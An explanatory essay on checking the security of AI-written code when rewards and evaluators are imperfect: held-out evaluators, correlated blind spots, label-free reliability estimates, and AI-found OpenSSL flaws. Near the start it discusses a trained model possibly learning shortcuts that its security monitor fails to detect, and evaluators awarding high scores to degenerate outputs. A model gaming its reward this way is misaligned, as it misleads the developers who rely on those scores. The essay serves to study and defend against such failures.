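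However, the same monitor that shaped the reward also determined which successes counted as legitimate, so the evaluation is circular. The trained model may have stopped using shortcuts, or it may have found some that the monitor doesn't detect. People could help settle this by examining a random sample of the attempts that the monitor passed.

A fixed reward can last if it checks a single, well-defined rule, so the claim that no fixed reward lasts is also too strong. A test that checks whether Bob can read Alice's invoice remains correct when a better model writes the application. But a fixed collection of such tests becomes inadequate, because a model can learn to pass all of them and still make mistakes that none of them cover. The Qwen Team's advice to keep updating the reward is therefore sound when the reward is meant to represent security in general.

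### Using an imperfect reward safely

Experts can't review enough code to supply the reward, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect automatic reward is to train without a security reward. Each of Le and colleagues' training runs needed about 262,000 verdicts (400 attempts at each of 655 tasks). At 20 minutes per review, that would take more than 87,000 hours, or over 40 years of full-time work.

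An imperfect evaluator can still be useful. Although CodeQL misses most flaws, its feedback led to eight more working, secure programs in the repair experiment. Lunghi and colleagues' results suggest using alerts selectively, for flaws that the analyser recognises well and the model can repair. Stopping training early also helps, since the hidden score may peak long before the reward does. Developers can find that peak only if they measure something other than the reward.

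Developers can do the first check with little effort before training, by giving the evaluator an empty file, a file with a syntax error and a program that always returns the same answer. If any of these earns a high security reward, the functional part of the reward has to keep the total low enough that the model doesn't learn to produce it. This check would have exposed the problem with Bandit's perfect scores.

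During training, developers need a held-out evaluator, one that never gives the model feedback. It should work differently from the reward. Bandit is a poor check on a model trained with Semgrep as the reward, because the two tools share rules for the most common patterns, including `eval` and unsafe XML parsing. Lunghi and colleagues found that the tools' flag rates rose and fell together on RiskyPy. If the reward comes from static analysis, attack tests are a better check. Developers who use the held-out score to choose the best version of the model have optimised against that score too, so they need another set of tests for the final result.

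Functionality should be measured on the same programs as security. Wu and colleagues report that ProSec, an older training method, raised CodeLlama's security rate on CyberSecEval from 64% to 77% but lowered its functionality score from 36% to 14% and halved the combined score.

Finally, experts should label programs from late in training, because the evaluator's error rates measured at the start may no longer hold. For example, they could label 200 programs that the evaluator passed early in training and 200 that it passed near the end, written for the same tasks. They would see all 400 in random order, without knowing which are which. If around 30% of the early programs are insecure, a rise of about nine percentage points or more would be hard to explain by chance, and would suggest that the model has shifted towards insecure code that the evaluator misses.

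The share of passing programs that are insecure matters, as well as any change in that share. In the redirect example, it was 60% both before and after training, so a comparison of the two groups would have found no change. Developers who discover such a flaw can add it to the reward and train again. The next check will then need new labels on new programs, because the old labels have become part of the training.

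## Deciding where the chain of checks can end

New labels on new programs still come from people who make mistakes, so someone could always ask for another check. Because budgets are finite, researchers have to accept some verdict unchecked, and where they stop checking determines what they take on trust.

| Checking stops when | The study still assumes that |
|---|---|
| Experts agree | They share no blind spot and have the right threat model |
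| Someone proves the code correct | The specification rules out every harm that matters, and the proof's model of the machine fits the real one |
| Different evaluators agree | They make different mistakes |
| Nobody finds a flaw later | Capable people looked for one, for long enough |

Expert agreement can be mistaken, since reviewers who don't know about the backslash address will all pass the repaired redirect.

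A formal proof comes closest to ending the chain of checks. For the repaired `get_invoice`, it could show that whatever number a customer requests, the function returns either nothing or an invoice with that customer's account number. This covers inputs that no tester would think of. A small program can check each step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote it. But if a customer closes an account and the company gives the number to somebody else, the new customer can read the old one's invoices. The proof is still valid because the account numbers match. An expert still has to read the specification to find omissions like this.

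The proof's model of the machine can also be incomplete. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, give the example of Spectre, a vulnerability revealed in 2018 that had no single faulty line of code. Software and hardware that each seemed correct leaked secrets together when processors guessed which instructions would come next and ran them early. A proof that ignored this guessing could not have ruled out Spectre.

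Waiting for later discoveries works only for software that people study or attack. Nobody is likely to report a vulnerability in one of the 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o wrote for Firouzi and Ghafari, because nobody uses them. The wait can be long even for important software. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

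### Two evaluators and one blind spot

Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so 4% of flaws get past both. If they miss the same flaws, 20% get past both and the second evaluator adds nothing. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is

0.04 + 0.16ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, 12% of flaws get past both, three times as many as independence would suggest.

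CodeQL's and Semgrep's errors overlapped almost as much as they could have on Firouzi and Ghafari's programs. About 42% of the insecure programs got past both tools. If the tools' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 30%. The highest possible figure was 46%, Semgrep's own miss rate.

That calculation needs labels. Without them, the overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals:

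1. Reviewer A finds 12 flaws and reviewer B, working separately, finds 10. They have 6 in common.
2. B found 6 of A's 12, so B's detection rate is about 50%.
3. If B finds half of all flaws, B's 10 are half of the total, which is therefore about 20.
4. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four remain unseen.

A small change in the number of shared findings changes the estimate considerably. With 5 flaws in common it would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the program contains another ten flaws of a kind that neither reviewer knows about, their findings don't change and the estimate is still 20, although the true total is 30. Dividing the work makes the estimate too high. If A concentrates on the login code and B on the payment code, they will have few findings in common even if they miss very little.

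### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate evaluators' error rates from their verdicts alone. Their example used anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients. The method first estimates the labels, for instance by majority vote, and calculates how often each evaluator disagrees with those estimates. It then estimates the labels again, giving more weight to the evaluators that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

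A simplified version shows why this can work. Take three evaluators whose errors are independent and equally common on secure and insecure programs. Let u be twice an evaluator's accuracy minus 1, so that a coin toss has a u of 0 and a perfect evaluator has a u of 1. If g₁₂ is the share of programs on which evaluators 1 and 2 agree, then

2g₁₂ − 1 = u₁ × u₂

The other two pairs give similar equations, and solving all three gives

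u₁² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)

Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of programs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then u₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so u₁ is 0.8 and the first evaluator is right 90% of the time, provided it does better than chance. The same calculation gives 80% for the second evaluator and 70% for the third.

The method doesn't need labels, but it does need the evaluators' errors to be independent, and it can fail badly when they aren't. Suppose two of the three evaluators are copies of one model, so they always make the same mistakes. The copies are right 70% of the time, and the third evaluator is right 90% of the time. The copies agree with each other on every program, and the third agrees with them on 66%. The formula then rates the copies as 100% accurate and the best evaluator as 66% accurate.

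Real evaluators can produce a misleading result too. The formula gives an accuracy of 91% for the AI judge, GPT-5.1, and 80% and 77% for Lunghi and colleagues' two engineers when applied to the agreement rates between them. A version with separate miss and false-alarm rates, like Dawid and Skene's, also ranks the judge first. But the judge may have ranked first only because it was stricter than one engineer and more lenient than the other. If the stricter engineer had the right threat model, the judge's recall was only 61%.

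De Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, relies on a rubric instead of independence. The rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria whose answers together determine the correct label. The "No-Data Algorithm" then tests a single evaluator on each item:

1. The evaluator labels the item and supplies a second item that should get the same answers under the rubric.
2. A verifier chooses one of two challenges at random. One checks whether matching parts of the two items meet the same criteria. The other checks whether the whole items get the same list of answers.
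3. If the evaluator passes, it supplies another item for the next round. If it fails, the test of that item ends.

An evaluator that doesn't know how to label the item might prepare for one of the two challenges, but not both. De Wynter puts its chance of passing r rounds at (1/4)ʳ, or 1 in 64 for three rounds. Choosing the challenge at random isn't enough to give that figure, because an evaluator that could always pass one of the two would have a 1 in 2 chance of passing each round, and a 1 in 8 chance of passing three.

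The main result is the success rate, the share of items on which the evaluator passes every round. In a test on chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data, the success rate clearly separated a rubric that GPT-4.1's prompts had been tuned for (about 87%) from an unfamiliar one (about 1%). But a high success rate doesn't guarantee accurate labels. GPT-4.1's labels were only 76% accurate with the familiar rubric. In another experiment, on strings of ones and zeros, a decision tree passed every challenge but labelled only 62% of the strings correctly.

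None of these experiments tested security verdicts, and writing the rubric for them would be the hard part. De Wynter acknowledges that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure". If the rubric required only that an address begin with `https://example.com`, a judge could pass every challenge and still approve the faulty redirect.

### Flaws that experts missed

There is now good evidence that AI models can find security flaws that experts overlook, which makes expert labels look like a poor final check. Much of this evidence comes from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that specialists have examined for decades.

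In January 2026, OpenSSL (2026) published an advisory disclosing 12 flaws in its software. The worst let a crafted message write past the end of a buffer before OpenSSL had checked whether the message was genuine, which might have allowed an attacker to run code. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), the security company AISLE claims that its AI system discovered all 12, while people chose the targets and supervised it.

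OpenSSL credits AISLE staff with reporting all 12 flaws, and an outside researcher with independently reporting one of them 33 days after AISLE did. The advisory confirms that the flaws were real and that AISLE reported them, but it doesn't mention AI, so the evidence for the AI system's role is the company's own account.

The same caution applies to the next release. Fort claims in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE's system found five of the seven flaws published in April. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits at least one flaw from that release jointly to AISLE staff and an Anthropic engineer.

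Later credits are more explicit about AI. In June, OpenSSL published 18 more flaws and credited the only high-severity one to Thai Duong of Calif.io, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". That flaw affected every version OpenSSL had analysed, including the 1.0.2 series, which dates from 2015. In August, OpenSSL credited two low-severity flaws to Filipe Casal of the security firm Trail of Bits "in collaboration with OpenAI". The advisories don't describe how people and models divided the work. Most credits name only people, who may have used AI, so nobody can use the credits to calculate what share of the flaws AI found.

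These discoveries show that expert review had missed real flaws, but not that a model would beat an expert given the same program and time. Lists of successes also leave out false alarms. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes Mythos's analysis of curl, a popular program for transferring data. The analysis report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

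### Confirming one flaw and ruling out the rest

A reviewer can often confirm a flaw without being able to find it. For example, an engineer who receives the crafted message that triggers January's worst OpenSSL flaw can send it to the old version under a memory checker, see the illegal write, and then repeat the test on the fixed version.

AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* argues that acceptance by OpenSSL's maintainers is a harder test than any synthetic benchmark, because the maintainers have little time and every reason to reject an unclear finding. Their acceptance is a good reason to trust the findings they accepted, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the system missed.

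Confirming a flaw still takes some expertise. The curl team had to know what behavior curl guarantees to its users, and someone has to decide whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. One of the June flaws in OpenSSL could write several gigabytes past the end of a buffer, but only if an application called a particular function directly and passed it about half a gigabyte of an attacker's text, so OpenSSL rated its severity low.

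Aitel and Geer call a flaw like this a hazard, which becomes a risk only if an attacker can reliably exploit it. In June 2025 they wrote that this sort of judgement remained firmly beyond AI. AI can now make more of these judgements. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) called the model strikingly capable at security tasks. Anthropic reports that it could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A working exploit is strong evidence that a hazard is a risk, though the software's owners still have to decide which harms matter.

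Certifying that no flaws remain is much harder, and neither people nor models have managed it for OpenSSL. Two weeks after the January advisory, an engineer at another company reported that the worst flaw also affected a second type of message, and OpenSSL added this in an update. In January, OpenSSL also fixed a flaw in which a file could specify a key too long for its buffer. In June, it had to fix the same feature again because a file could specify a key only one byte long, which gave an attacker a 1 in 256 chance of getting a forged file accepted.

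In June OpenSSL also fixed two encryption methods that could accept forged messages if the encrypted part was empty. In August it fixed a similar mistake in two others.

The June credits allow a rough estimate of how many flaws were still unpublished. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported 7 of the 18 flaws and everyone else reported 13, with 2 in common. Capture-recapture gives 7 × 13 / 2, or about 46 flaws in total, which leaves 28 unpublished. This estimate is unreliable because it rests on only two shared findings, and it would be too high if the reporters specialised in different parts of the library. Nine more flaws followed in August, including one that Amazon Web Services had reported in May.

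Repeated discoveries also provide evidence on whether software bugs are sparse or dense, a question Aitel and Geer consider fundamental. Removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but hardly matters if there are 6,000. If OpenSSL had thousands of flaws that were equally easy to find, separate reporters would rarely report the same one. But 6 of the 18 June flaws and 4 of the 9 August flaws had more than one separate reporter. This suggests that the flaws today's searchers can find are fairly sparse, although reporters who use the same AI models may also be drawn to the same flaws. The overlap can't show how many flaws exist that none of these searchers can find.

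Better models reduce the value of old "secure" labels, but not of "insecure" labels backed by a working attack. Each "secure" label should include the date, the time spent and the tools used, so that researchers can re-examine a sample of these labels with a stronger model.

### What an AI assistant costs in independence

If models find flaws that experts miss, one solution is to let experts use them while labelling. In *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI agent labelled the same 100 known vulnerabilities by identifying the commit that introduced each one. The person was one of the paper's authors and had nine years of programming experience. The person and the agent chose exactly the same commit in 71 cases.

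Agreement is stronger evidence here than on a yes-or-no question, because a project's history contains many commits to choose from. Lu and colleagues calculate that chance would produce agreement in about 1% of cases, which gives a kappa of 0.71. But the person and the agent read the same vulnerability descriptions and used some of the same tools, so both could have made the same mistake.

The agent's contribution is clearest for a flaw in pac4j, a Java security library that accepted unsigned login tokens. A developer introduced the faulty code in 2016, and a later commit moved it to a new file in 2018. Git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line, traces the code back only to the 2018 move. The agent searched the whole history for the faulty code and found the 2016 commit. Relying on git blame alone would have meant treating two years of vulnerable versions as safe.

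A second person settled the 29 disagreements after seeing the first person's notes and the agent's reasoning. This may well produce better labels, since the first person and the agent could each have found evidence that the other overlooked. But the second person's decision isn't a third independent opinion, because the agent's reasoning may have swayed it, and a reviewer comparing two answers is less likely to look for a third. The agent matched the first person in 71% of cases but found 84% of the commits in the final answer key, so the second person seems to have sided with it fairly often. Lu and colleagues warn that the agent's score isn't an independent evaluation, because the agent helped create the key.

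A security engineer with 16 years of experience then reviewed a random 11 of the 100 final labels and confirmed them. Even if all 11 were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 24%. A random 11 would also include only about three of the disputed cases.

It would have been better for the second person to label the 29 disputed cases blind, mixed with 29 of the agreed ones, before seeing any answers. Lu and colleagues cite half an hour per vulnerability for similar work, so the 58 cases would have taken about 29 hours. Comparing the second person's answers before and after seeing the agent's reasoning would show how often it changed their mind. The blind answers would also check a sample of the 71 agreed labels, which the second person never reviewed.

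### Whether checking stays cheaper than writing

Even assisted experts can't check everything. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI code reviewer that OpenAI trained and deployed. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. If a person took 20 minutes to review each change, one day's changes would take over 33,000 hours.

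Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take less computation than generating it. A model may have to search through many possibilities to write a correct change, but it often needs only one good guess about what might fail, and a test of that guess, to show that a change is wrong. They studied this by varying how much computation the reviewer could spend looking for problems that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code.

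This supports the claim that finding an error can take little computation. It doesn't show the same for ruling out errors, because the test set contained only problems that people had already identified. If the reviewer found a new one, the test couldn't show whether it was right. Recall also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as the reviewer used less computation, so the saving in computation may be smaller for the code that most needs automatic checking.

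OpenAI also designed the reviewer to stay silent when it is unsure, because developers ignore tools that raise too many false alarms. The value of a comment, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a reviewer's comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment is then worth making only if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. A reviewer that follows this rule won't report a problem it rates as 20% likely. This rule is sensible for a developer's assistant, but a study that treats the absence of a comment as "secure" will miss many flaws. For serious vulnerabilities the savings are much larger, so the threshold should be lower. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

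The reviewer and the code generator also use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues can't measure this directly, so they compare the reviewer's comments on AI-written and human-written changes. Developers changed their code after 46% of its comments on fully AI-written changes and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But these percentages don't account for problems the reviewer missed.
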